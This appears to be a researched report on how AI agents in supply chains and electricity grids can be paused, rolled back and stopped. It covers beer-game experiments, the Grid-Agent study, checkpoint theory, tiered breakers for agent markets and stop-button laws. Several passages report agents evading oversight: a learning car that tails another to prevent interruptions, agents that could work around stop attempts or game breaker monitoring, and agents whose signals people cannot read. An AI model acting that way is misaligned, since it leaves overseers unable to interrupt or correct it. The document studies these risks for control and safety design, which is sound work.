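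Replacing a single agent above the retailer with a more advanced one reduced that company's costs but raised the chain's total costs. A simple fixed rule that based orders on recent demand and counted incoming shipments produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect, so outperforming students is a fairly low standard for an ordering agent.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of inventory tasks. Most of the five models they tested showed human-like biases. A few, including GPT-4.1, largely avoided these biases when placing a one-off order, but their results on the bullwhip effect were disappointing.

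Experiments have had mixed results on whether sharing stock information helps. Sharing reduced the variance of orders in every setup that Jiang and colleagues tested, and for GPT-5 the mean fell from 31 to 14. But *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that Llama and Qwen agents mostly failed to use the information. GPT-4 used it well as retailer and wholesaler, but its orders as distributor and factory became much more erratic in some games. The benefit seems to depend on the model and its place in the chain, so a company can't assume that a measure that works for human planners will also steady its agents' orders.

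### Collaborating agents that hoarded stock

*The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025) reports a more dramatic failure in a simulated chain of a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer, with customers asking for about ten units a day over 150 days. In the collaborative version, the manufacturer ordered for the whole chain and the retailer stopped placing orders. The manufacturer's warehouse filled up while the retailer ran out, and the chain often met less than 5% of customer demand. A conventional system with fixed stock targets met about 11%.

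Dhar presents this as behaviour that emerged from the interaction of AI agents, but the paper also identifies a simpler cause. The program had no step for sending goods from the manufacturer to the retailer, so any decision-maker, human or artificial, would have starved the retailer of stock.

Fixed rules also simulated important parts of the AI. When the chain faced a transport disruption, a search picked a strategy from three prepared descriptions, and an ordinary program read its delay and cost. The panel of "experts" that rated the strategies also followed programmed rules. The study is therefore weak evidence about how language models behave when they collaborate. Its conventional system is a poor baseline because it left almost nine-tenths of demand unmet.

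After Dhar added a step that sent stock to the retailer, the chain met all demand during the simulated disruption. The earlier failure is an accidental example of a pause. The retailer had stopped ordering and nothing else moved goods to it, so customers went without beer that was one stage away. If a company pauses its ordering agents, somebody else may have to keep moving existing stock to where customers need it.

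### The missing test of a halt

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) came closest to a deliberate test of stopping agents in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*. They ran 240 ten-week beer games and gave the agents a way to ask a user for approval. The agents' instructions ranged between leaving every decision to the user and acting without the user. But the user was a short program that approved every request, so it never stopped an order.

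Agents that acted more independently had lower costs as distributor and higher costs as retailer. The results for the wholesaler and factory were too uncertain to show an effect. Because the simulated user never refused or gave advice, these differences don't measure the value of human supervision. They probably reflect how the different instructions changed the agents' decisions. Ten weeks is also short for a game in which goods arrive at least four weeks after they are ordered.

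A proper test would halt the agents for different lengths of time, both shorter and longer than the lead time, and follow costs for many weeks after the restart. It would need to compare halting one company with halting all four, and to test whether telling suppliers about the halt makes a difference. Researchers would also have to repeat each version many times, because GPT-5 mini's results varied so much between games with identical settings that a single comparison could easily make a harmful halt look useful.

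### Automatic ordering in real companies

Large retailers already let AI systems order goods. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes Alibaba employees, reports that by October 2025 one such system managed replenishment for every product that Alibaba itself sells on its shopping site Tmall. The system covers more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives its scale as over 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses. *DeepStock* also cites published accounts of ordering systems based on machine learning at Amazon and the Chinese retailer JD.com.

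Alibaba's system uses a neural network that is not a language model. The network learned by reinforcement learning, trying out decisions in simulations built from past sales and adjusting itself according to the results. It sets a target stock level for each product, using information such as forecasts and recent sales. The system then orders enough to bring stock, including goods on the way, up to that target, as the retailer in Chen and colleagues' model does.

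This rule subtracts pipeline inventory every time, so the system starts from the calculation that language-model agents tend to get wrong.

Under the same rule, if a product sells 10 units a day and a pause makes the system miss five daily orders, its next order makes up all 50 units, provided the target hasn't changed. If thousands of products restarted together, suppliers would receive a surge of orders unless Alibaba spread them out.

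A long pause could also affect what the system learns. The survey reports that Alibaba retrains it about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. When a product sells out, sales no longer show how much customers wanted, so Alibaba estimates demand from when it ran out. A product that is out of stock all day has no such time to use. If a pause emptied many shelves, the next version of the system would be trained on weeks of poor estimates.

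Trumpler and colleagues mention Pactum AI, whose agents handle many supplier negotiations for companies such as Walmart. Negotiating a contract carries different risks from placing weekly orders, because either side can usually refuse before any goods move.

The beer game resembles these businesses mainly in its delays. It has one product, one supplier for each company and fixed delivery times. Nobody can cancel an order, find another supplier or overrule an agent. There are also no rival customers, so a company that stops ordering can't lose its supplier's capacity to them, as the carmakers did. This could make a pause look safer than it is.

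The cost figures are even harder to apply elsewhere. They come from small or older models playing for a few months of simulated time, and newer models may order more steadily. Alibaba's system also places orders for only one company, while AI agents run every company in the game. The game would be a closer match if Alibaba's suppliers automated their ordering too, because their systems would then react to Alibaba's orders, and Alibaba's system would react to their deliveries.

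## Rollback by AI agents that control a simulated grid

The beer-game experiments never tested whether anyone could undo the agents' decisions. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of language-model agents that corrects faults on a simulated electricity grid. If a plan fails, the system returns the grid to its state before the plan. This rollback restores only a computer's record of switches, batteries and demand. On a real grid, electricity would have flowed in the meantime, and other agents might have reacted.

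### How Grid-Agent corrects a fault

Grid-Agent deals with three kinds of fault: a voltage outside its permitted range, a line carrying more than its rating, and a part of the network that has lost its connection to the rest. It uses a power-flow program, which calculates the voltages and flows that result from a given arrangement of switches, generation and demand. Five agents divide the work:

1. The Topology Agent reads the network's layout and operating data and lists the faults.
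2. The Planner Agent, a language model with instructions to act as an expert operator, writes a list of actions. It should try switches first, then batteries, and reduce users' demand only if those are not enough.
3. The Executor Agent turns each action into a command for the power-flow program and applies it to a separate copy of the network. Before doing so, it checks that the command is valid and that the program can still find a solution.
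4. The Validator Agent recalculates the whole network to see whether the faults have gone and whether new ones have appeared. If the plan hasn't improved matters, the system restores the copy and asks for another plan.
5. The Summarizer Agent explains a successful solution in plain language and saves it as an example for training.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the Planner receives data on every component only when the network is small. For larger networks, it receives a summary that focuses on the faults and the equipment near them.

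### Results on three test networks

The researchers used three standard test networks and created seven cases with a script.

| Test network | Lines | Controllable devices | Faults in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 30-bus | 41 | 3 | Five faults; overloaded lines only |
| CIGRE medium-voltage | 15 | 9 | 14 faults; five connection points cut off |
| IEEE 69-bus | 68 | 8 | 18 faults; 29 faults; 13 connection points cut off |

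Six language models were tested as the Planner. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved every case. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 63% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano 44%. Only 3% of GPT-4.1 nano's actions reduced users' demand, which may explain why it failed in cases that could only be resolved by reducing demand.

The best models corrected nearly three faults per action, because opening or closing one switch can relieve several overloaded parts of a network. Gemini 2.5 Flash took less than six seconds on average, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than 16. These times are quick by a human operator's standards but far too slow for a cascade like Spain's.

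These results show that a language model can plan sensible corrections on a small network, but not that it does so better than existing software. Zhang and colleagues compare only language models with one another and leave a comparison with conventional optimisation programs to future work, although they write that Grid-Agent outperforms traditional methods. They also haven't tested it on transmission grids with thousands of connection points. The only transmission network among the three they used has 30.

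### What the rollback restores

When the Validator rejects a plan, the system restores the copy of the network to its state before the plan. No real switch has moved and no user has lost power, so the Planner can make mistakes without physical consequences.

The paper's text says an automatic rollback guarantees steady progress, but the printed algorithm has no such step. Instead, each new round of planning starts from the network as the failed plan left it. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the system rolled back or how well it would have done without rollback, so it is unclear how much rollback contributed to the perfect scores.

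The Planner can choose where to place a limited number of batteries in the simulation, and a rollback deletes them. Undoing a placement is easier than it would be on a real grid, where a crew would have to install each battery or drive it there.

The simulated batteries also have no limit on how long they can run. If *P* is a battery's active power, *Q* its reactive power and *S* its rating, the main constraint is

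*P² + Q² ≤ S²*

A real battery also has a stored energy *E*, which falls as it discharges. Ignoring losses, and counting *P* as positive when the battery supplies power,

*dE/dt = −P*, with *E* between zero and the battery's capacity

Grid-Agent has no such equation. Its rollback can restore a battery perfectly because using the battery consumed nothing in the first place.

### Checkpoints, held output and compensating actions

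Computer scientists worked out the main difficulties of rollback decades before language models existed. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state. A program running alone can return to its latest checkpoint and continue. If several programs exchange messages, their checkpoints must also be consistent with each other. If one program's checkpoint records that it received a message, the sender's checkpoint must record that the message was sent. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a set of checkpoints that reflects an event must also reflect the events that caused it.

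In 1975, the computer scientist Brian Randell described how one program's rollback can force others to undo their work. Suppose agents A and B start at 1:00 and save their checkpoints at different times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:10 | A saves a checkpoint |
| 1:20 | A sends B a message, which B receives |
| 1:30 | B saves a checkpoint |
| 1:40 | B sends A a message, which A receives |
| 1:50 | A saves a checkpoint |
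| 2:00 | B fails |

B returns to its 1:30 checkpoint, where it has not yet sent the 1:40 message. A's 1:50 checkpoint includes that message, so A has to return to 1:10. But at 1:10 A has not yet sent the 1:20 message, which B's checkpoint includes, so B has to start again from 1:00. Through what engineers call the domino effect, one failure at B has undone an hour of B's work and 50 minutes of A's.

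Programs can avoid the domino effect by saving their checkpoints together, or by logging messages and replaying them. This is harder on a grid because the agents may never send each other messages. In Spain, one plant's disconnection changed the voltage at others, and no log recorded which relay had influenced which. To undo one agent's action, an operator would have to work out from the physics which other agents had responded to it.

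Even a consistent set of checkpoints covers only the programs themselves. Elnozahy and co-authors explain in their 2002 survey of rollback methods that a program cannot take back output it has already sent to the outside world. The system therefore has to hold each output until it is certain it will never need to roll back to a point before that output was produced. Legally required delays before irreversible actions apply a similar idea to AI agents.

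When a system holds output on a grid, an overloaded line keeps heating up while the command waits. Holding output ensures that a program's records match what it has done, but it does not correct a bad command.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed another approach for long database operations in 1987. They divided an operation into steps and gave each step a compensating action. They called such a sequence a saga. If *T₁* and *T₂* have finished when the third step fails, the system runs their compensating actions *C₂* and *C₁*:

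*T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁*

Because each step takes effect immediately, the system doesn't need to hold output for long. But compensation may not restore the original situation. On a grid, compensation might mean recharging a battery, which takes time and spare electricity.

### A line, a battery and a rollback

Suppose two lines supply a town, and each can carry 8 MW. The town uses 10 MW in the afternoon and 18 MW from 6 to 9 p.m. A battery in the town holds 6 megawatt-hours (MWh) when full and can charge or discharge at up to 2 MW. The evening plan is to discharge it at 2 MW for all three hours, which leaves 16 MW for the lines, the most they can carry.

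At 3 p.m., a switching agent opens one of the lines because of a faulty reading. The other line would now have to carry all 10 MW, so a battery agent starts discharging the battery at 2 MW. At 5 p.m., the operator discovers the mistake, restores the switching agent's 3 p.m. checkpoint and closes the line again.

| | Record from 3 p.m. | Grid just before the rollback | Grid just after the rollback |
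|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty agent's line | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Battery output | 0 MW | 2 MW | 2 MW |
| Energy in the battery | 6 MWh | 2 MWh | 2 MWh |

The line has returned to its earlier state, but the battery is still discharging because nobody has told its agent to stop. If this continues, the battery will be empty at 6 p.m., when the evening peak begins.

The operator could restore the battery agent's 3 p.m. checkpoint as well. The two agents' records would then agree, but both would be wrong about the battery. The town has already used 4 MWh from it, and restoring a checkpoint can't recharge it. If the agents follow the restored evening plan, the battery runs out at 7 p.m. and the town is 2 MW short for two hours. A simulator like Grid-Agent's would still approve the plan, because 2 MW is within the battery's power limit.

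A compensating action can repair some of the damage. The lines have spare capacity between 5 and 6 p.m., so the battery can recharge at 2 MW and reach 4 MWh, ignoring losses, which is enough for two of the three peak hours. If the operator had noticed the mistake at 4 p.m., an hour of recharging would have filled the battery before the peak.

The order of the reversal also matters. A saga undoes the latest step first, so it would stop the battery before closing the open line. The line still in service would then carry 10 MW, 2 MW more than its limit. Closing the open line first and then stopping the battery is better, even though the agents acted in that same order. Lines can usually tolerate a short overload, so the saga's order might do no harm here, but a program that always used it could cause a new fault on a more heavily loaded grid.

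The operator would do best to measure the battery and make a new plan instead of restoring the old one. With 4 MWh in the battery at 6 p.m., the town is 2 MWh short for the evening. A new plan could spread the shortage over the three hours, so users would give up about 0.7 MW throughout instead of 2 MW in the last hour.

### What happens when agents resume

The study by Wu and colleagues, published in August 2026, tested what happens when agents continue from a restored checkpoint. The software agents did tasks such as running commands, querying databases and moving around a simulated household, so the study provides no direct evidence about grids. The researchers used five systems that can save and restore an agent's work. Some save the agent's conversation and progress, some mainly save its files, and one saves the whole virtual computer the agent runs on.

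The researchers ran 347 tasks on each system, 1,735 runs in all, and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each run. They looked for five problems that could change the outcome of the task. The grid examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the study.

| Problem after the rollback | Share of runs | Possible example on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omitted some of the agent's own data | 67.2% | The agent's plan returns without the list of switches it has operated |
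| The restored data came from different moments | 28.2% | A plan carries a "passed" mark that belongs to a later version |
| The outside world had changed | 11.4% | The battery holds less energy than the record shows |
| The agent chose differently when it repeated a step | 67.7% | The agent reduces demand where it had previously opened a line |
| An action had taken effect but its record was lost | 2.3% | The agent starts a second battery because it has no record of the first |

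These figures count hazards, many of which would have caused no harm in practice. The last problem was rare mainly because few of the tasks affected anything outside the test system. Almost every action by agents controlling a grid would affect the outside world, so the problem could be far more common on a grid.

The system that saved the whole virtual computer avoided the first two problems. It still had the others, because a larger checkpoint doesn't stop the outside world from changing or make a language model repeat its earlier choice. The old remedy of replaying a log of messages is also less reliable, because an agent that receives the same messages again may reply differently. A recovery system therefore has to save the agent's replies too.

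To look more closely at actions with outside effects, Wu and colleagues then built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages, or created or changed resources. They interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. When the agent acted before recording, it repeated the action after the restart in 90 cases. When it recorded before acting, recovery failed in 93 cases, because the record showed an action that had never happened. The interruption always came at the worst moment, so these numbers don't measure how often such failures occur in normal use. They do show that changing the order of the two steps doesn't solve the problem.

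One remedy is to use commands that are safe to repeat. Sending a grid agent the command "set the battery to 2 MW" twice has the same effect as sending it once, but repeating "increase the battery's output by 2 MW" is dangerous because it raises the output again. The outside service can also keep its own lasting record of each action, which the agent checks before trying again.

The wording of a saved plan can also cause problems. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions, such as "now" and "current state", whose meaning depended on when the agent read them. In the example above, a plan to use the battery's "current" energy would mean 6 MWh if read at 3 p.m. and 2 MWh if read at 5 p.m. Saving the amount of energy and the time would let an agent notice that the plan was out of date.

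*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It found that the works focused more on storing and retrieving that information than on controlling or recovering it.

### Testing before acting

Grid-Agent's design suggests a good reply to these worries. If agents test every plan in a simulator and act only on those that pass, they avoid many bad actions that would otherwise have to be undone. In the worked example, a simulation would have shown that opening one line would overload the other. The switching agent could then have rejected the plan, or at least asked an operator to check the reading.

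Some grid actions are also reversible in practice. Operators routinely switch lines and reactors in and out, and can usually close a line again if the voltages at its two ends still match. Rouco's simulation of reversing the Spanish operator's switching before the blackout suggests that undoing such actions can be valuable.

Testing first therefore seems clearly better than relying on rollback afterwards, but its value depends on the simulator. A simulator that doesn't model stored energy can't predict that a battery will run out. Xia (2026) notes in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that an error in the measurements or network records can also go undetected by both the agent and its safety check if they rely on the same data.

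Simulation can also miss the combined effect of several agents' plans. Suppose a line is overloaded by 2 MW and two battery agents each test a plan to supply 2 MW. Each simulation assumes that the other battery stays off, so both plans pass. If both agents act, they supply 4 MW, drain the batteries twice as fast as necessary and may push the voltage too high. A shared simulator would prevent this if every agent had to use it and it tested plans one at a time, including each approved plan in the next test.

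The reversible actions also have to stay reversible for long enough. In the worked example, closing the line was easy at any time, but the consequences of having opened it grew by 2 MWh every hour. A system may need no other recovery plan if it can undo a switch within a minute, but it does need one if undoing the switch takes two hours.

### How far AI agents control real grids

In late 2026, AI agents mostly advise grid operators. *Market Insight*, from the consultancy Verdantix, reports growing use of AI for forecasting, planning and monitoring equipment, but limited use for autonomous real-time control, which it attributes to security, regulatory and operational risks.

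Descriptions of particular systems fit this account. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, calls its GridMind system a "reasoning co-pilot" for operators. *Enline* (2026), a case study from the European electricity industry association Eurelectric, describes agents that run studies with control-room software and brief staff on the results. The agents in OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* write nightly reports on outages, answer questions about procedures and raise alerts for human reviewers. OATI sells grid software, so it has little reason to understate what its agents can do.

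Researchers and funders want AI to be more directly involved in running grids. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. The review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift from models that only analyse data to agents that take part in planning, operations and power restoration. But *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes deploying such agents at real transmission companies as still challenging, even for grid studies.

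Poor records are one obstacle to rollback. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most electricity companies could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Such a company could not reliably undo an agent's actions, because it would not know which actions to undo or which other decisions had depended on them.

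As long as agents only advise operators, pausing them does not directly change the grid, for example by opening a line or stopping a battery. The operators may work more slowly without the advice. Pausing would be riskier if agents gained direct control of switches and batteries, or if a company cut so many staff that the remaining operators could not manage without the agents.

### A scenario with agents at every level

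*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a hypothetical grid controlled by AI agents. The agents operate in homes, in companies that pool the output of many homes, in national control rooms and on the links between countries. The study notes that control rooms today rely mainly on human operators.

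In the scenario, the agents adapt to one another without central coordination. They develop their own signals to work together efficiently, but people can't read them. The signals work in normal conditions but stop working after an unexpected disturbance or deliberate interference. The agents then stop coordinating, protective functions fail, and a local problem grows into a large blackout. Operators take a long time to restore power because they can't tell what went wrong.

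The study also describes trading agents that copy each other's purchases. A favourable forecast leads some agents to buy electricity, the price rises, and other agents buy because it is rising. The price can then collapse as suddenly as share prices did in the flash crash of 2010. An exchange could halt this trading, but the power plants and batteries would still have to match demand during the halt.

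Darius and colleagues assembled this scenario from research on separate parts of the problem, such as agents that learned to communicate in laboratory tasks. They did not simulate the whole sequence, and the scenario is not evidence that such a blackout is likely.

If agents did develop their own signals, rollback would become harder. An agent restored to last month's version would use last month's signals, while the others used newer ones. It might ignore their messages or, worse, misread them. Something similar happened at Knight Capital, where an old program treated a reused signal as an instruction to trade. To avoid this, operators would have to restore all the agents to versions that used the same signals, and those versions might have learned to run a grid with different power plants, batteries and demand.

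## Proposed breakers and legal duties to stop AI agents

If AI agents came to run grids, vehicles and deliveries, someone would need to be able to stop many of them at once. Researchers have proposed breakers to do this, modelled on trading halts, and a few governments have passed laws that require AI systems to have a stop function. These proposals and laws deal with AI agents directly, but people have little experience of applying them to physical services. Operators of chemical plants and railways have much longer experience of stopping safely, though mostly with simple machines and human staff.

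### Tiered breakers for networks of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that many AI agents of limited ability could together do anything a person can, by passing each task to the agent best suited to it. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this combined ability, so the paper proposes a controlled market where agents would trade their services and overseers could watch and restrict what passes between them.

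The market's breakers would monitor activity for warning signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. The market might first charge more for each transaction or limit how often certain fast-acting agents can make requests. It could then apply the same measures to a whole section of the market, and ultimately pause all "non-essential" agent activity. A halt would automatically trigger an analysis, and full operation would resume only after the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

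A breaker of this design can act on weaker evidence, because slowing a few agents is less disruptive than stopping all of them. Because it measures activity, it could also catch a failure like Knight Capital's, where the number of trades was extraordinary but most prices were not. Overseers would not need to understand how each agent works, because they would control the channel through which the agents deal with one another. Tomašev and colleagues argue that this could make a network of agents easier to govern than a single very capable system, whose reasoning is hidden inside it.

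They would also keep details of the monitoring from the agents, so the agents couldn't game it. Secrecy would weaken the magnet effect too, since an agent can't rush to act before a limit it doesn't know about. But the owner of a pump or battery needs to know in advance when its agent might be slowed or stopped, so it can prepare.

### Slowing agents that run physical services

A breaker in a market can measure only what passes through the market. The relays in Spain interacted through voltage, not messages, so a count of transactions would have shown nothing unusual.

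A surge of transactions can also be an appropriate response to an emergency. When a storm brings down power lines, agents that manage batteries, vehicle chargers and repair crews may need to make far more agreements than usual. A breaker that reacts to the surge would slow them when they need to act quickly.

Even a mild limit can amount to a halt if the equipment needs frequent attention. Suppose a process can drift towards a dangerous limit at a rate of up to *r*, and its agent normally keeps it a distance *M* away. The agent must then be able to act at least once every

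*M/r*

If a water tank is 30 centimetres from overflowing and the level can rise by 3 centimetres a minute, the agent has ten minutes to act. A limit of one command every five minutes would be safe, but one every half hour could cause a flood. The people who set the market's limits would need to know how much time each agent that controls equipment has to act.

The exemption for essential activity raises a similar problem. A hospital's stock agent is essential, but it may depend on a supplier's warehouse agent, which depends on a haulier's scheduling agent, which depends on the agent that charges the lorries. If only the hospital's agent were exempt, it would keep placing orders that nobody delivers. Texas made this mistake in 2021, when electricity companies cut power to gas sites that supplied power plants.

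Whether an agent is essential also depends on how long the pause lasts. If the hospital holds five days of supplies, the haulier's agent can safely stop for a day but not for a week. The exemption also leaves an essential agent running even if that agent is causing the trouble.

The condition for restarting could make a pause last too long. Aircraft could wait at their gates for the nearly six hours NATS took to fix its system, but a generator with four hours of fuel could run out if the agent that orders its fuel were paused for that long. A breaker for physical services therefore needs a plan for resuming essential work while the cause is still unknown.

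Tomašev and colleagues avoid many of these difficulties by keeping the market apart from critical infrastructure. They also want people to check agents' decisions before those decisions affect the outside world. A general pause could then be nearly as harmless as a trading halt. But they acknowledge that most of agents' value comes from affecting the real world, and that people might be unable to check so many decisions.

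The breakers therefore seem better suited to agents that buy, sell and plan than to agents that control equipment. But even a planning agent may have passed work to others. For example, pausing an agent that has booked a lorry doesn't recall the lorry. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for a record of every task an agent has delegated, and for safe procedures for resuming work.

### How interruptions change what agents learn

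If agents learn from experience, an interruption can also affect them after it ends. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The cars gain reward for arriving quickly and lose it for driving too close together. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision.

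Bob's car learns that following closely prevents the interruptions. Both cars then travel faster, which outweighs the small penalty for being too close. If Adam later needs to brake on a snowy road, his brakes will still work, but he can't use them safely because of how the cars have learned to drive.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied the problem for a single agent in 2016. They wanted an interrupted agent to learn the behaviour that would be best if the interruptions stopped. With several learning agents, each one's best behaviour depends on the others, so El Mhamdi and colleagues set a different standard. It requires that interruptions neither prevent the agents from continuing to try every action in every situation nor change what an agent learns from a given action in a given situation.

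Q-learning, a common method, can meet this standard. An agent keeps an estimate *Q(x, a)* of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *x*. After receiving reward *r* and reaching state *y*, it updates the estimate:

*new Q(x, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(x, a) + α × (r + γ × the highest Q in state y)*

Here *α* sets how fast the agent learns and *γ* how much it values later rewards. The update uses the best action available in the next state, even if a person prevents the agent from taking it. Another method, SARSA, uses the action that actually comes next.

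Suppose *r* is 1 and *γ* is 0.9. The best next action is worth 10, but a person forces the agent to stop, which is worth 2. Q-learning moves its estimate towards 1 + 0.9 × 10, or 10. SARSA moves its estimate towards 1 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8, so it learns to avoid what it was doing before the interruption. A modified version of SARSA prevents this by using an action the agent would have chosen without interruption.

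With several agents, Q-learning alone is not enough. For example, two agents might each control a pump feeding the same tank. They earn 10 points when exactly one pump runs and nothing otherwise. Pump B normally runs all the time, so agent A should keep its pump off. Engineers then interrupt B for maintenance and keep it off 80% of the time.

If A sees only its own actions, it learns that running its pump earns 8 points on average and staying off earns 2. When the maintenance ends, A keeps its pump on while B's is also running, and the tank overflows. If A also observes B's actions, it can learn a separate value for each combination of actions and avoid the mistake. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that agents that see only their own actions can also meet the standard if they can detect interruptions and discard what they observed during them.

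In the pump example, discarding those observations preserves A's normal behaviour, but A would then also keep its pump off during the maintenance, and the tank could run dry. An agent therefore needs instructions for what to do while a neighbour is paused, as well as a way to avoid learning the wrong lesson from the pause.

The proofs also assume conditions that infrastructure can't provide. Agents must be able to reach every state from every other and keep trying every action, but a car can't return to the road after a serious crash, and no operator would let an agent repeatedly overload a transformer. Agents based on language models don't usually update themselves after every action, so the danger for them would come when a company retrained them on records that included a pause, as Alibaba might with its ordering system.

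### Stops in chemical plants and on railways

Engineers and lawmakers have long had to decide how to stop machines that are dangerous to stop. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, distinguishes four kinds of stop: simple, sequenced, networked and distributed. For each, Perez asks what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts.

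An escalator is simple to stop because anyone can see the danger and press a button, but even this can fail. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and passengers walked by for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. The transport authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another passenger in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes.

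A chemical plant must be shut down in sequence. It may contain hot material that is under pressure or still reacting, so cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause an explosion or a gas release. Trained operators follow written steps, while sensors and automatic valves bring the plant to a defined safe state if a reading crosses a limit. In a common design, the valves also move to their safe positions when they lose power or a signal.

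These systems still depend on people and software. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, operators misread several alarms during a gas release that killed four workers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that attackers had built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

When a train halts, a railway needs a way to stop the train behind, which may otherwise hit it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stopped train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rails. A driver who set one off had to stop and, if no further signal followed, assume there was danger. Today, a crew can clip a wire across both rails, which makes the signalling system treat that stretch of track as occupied and set the signals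 protecting it to stop.

Infrastructure agents could use the same principle. When an agent is paused, it or the system that paused it would automatically warn everyone whose own agents depend on the paused one. Such a warning would have helped the supplier in the earlier ordering example, which mistook a missing order for a fall in demand.

Railways also limit what a passenger's alarm can do. On modern British trains, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. But passengers need to know that someone has received the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers saw little response to their alarms. About 13 people, including children, climbed out onto the track.

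Stopping an AI agent requires action in several places because its work is spread over several companies' equipment. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply, which backup generators make harder to cut. Stopping an agent at one of these places may leave its work running elsewhere. If a haulier's agent has already sent instructions to 50 lorries, switching off the model prevents new instructions, but the lorries still follow the old ones.

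A capable agent may work around an attempt to stop it, so the stop should rely on controls that the agent can't change. An agent that obeys stop commands too readily is also dangerous. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. A vehicle fleet that obeyed a forged stop command could block a city's roads.

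### What counts as a safe state

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. The examples in the table are comparisons with earlier cases and do not come from the standard.

| Category | What happens | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power immediately | A relay disconnects a solar plant |
| 1 | The machine stops under control and then loses power | A driverless car pulls over, parks and shuts down |
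| 2 | The machine stops under control but keeps its power | A driverless car waits at a junction with its computers running |

The categories are useful because an instruction to stop a machine is incomplete until an engineer decides whether the machine needs power to stop and whether it needs power to stay stopped. But the categories describe one machine, so they don't show whether stopping it will endanger others. An airliner in flight fits none of them because it has to land before it can stop.

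A stop that depends on power may fail hours after it takes effect. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer did not apply enough hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

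The European Union's AI Act refers to a safe state but does not define it. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let a human overseer interrupt the systems with a stop button or similar procedure, so that they "come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk systems include safety components used to run road traffic and supplies of electricity, gas and water, so the requirement, once it takes effect, will apply to some of the systems that are hardest to stop safely.

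The company that supplies the system must build the stop function, and the company that uses the system must assign someone to oversee it. If the company using the system has reason to think it presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier or distributor and the authorities. Perez points out that no public authority can operate the stop function, and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

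Article 14 also applies to each system separately, so, like California's minimal risk condition, it doesn't cover the effect of many cars stopping at once. For infrastructure, a useful definition of a safe state would specify how long a system can stay in that state and what happens if many systems enter it at once.

### Laws on stopping AI

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from several countries and international bodies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible, and only three of those cover an AI system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese law. Under the South Korean law, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's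 authorities can require a company to suspend a system after a serious incident.

None of the forty specifies the order in which to shut down the parts of a system, or who may approve a restart and on what evidence. Two American bills did address the danger of shutting a system down. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 but not passed, lists switching to a backup system or an earlier version among the measures the government should consider requiring.

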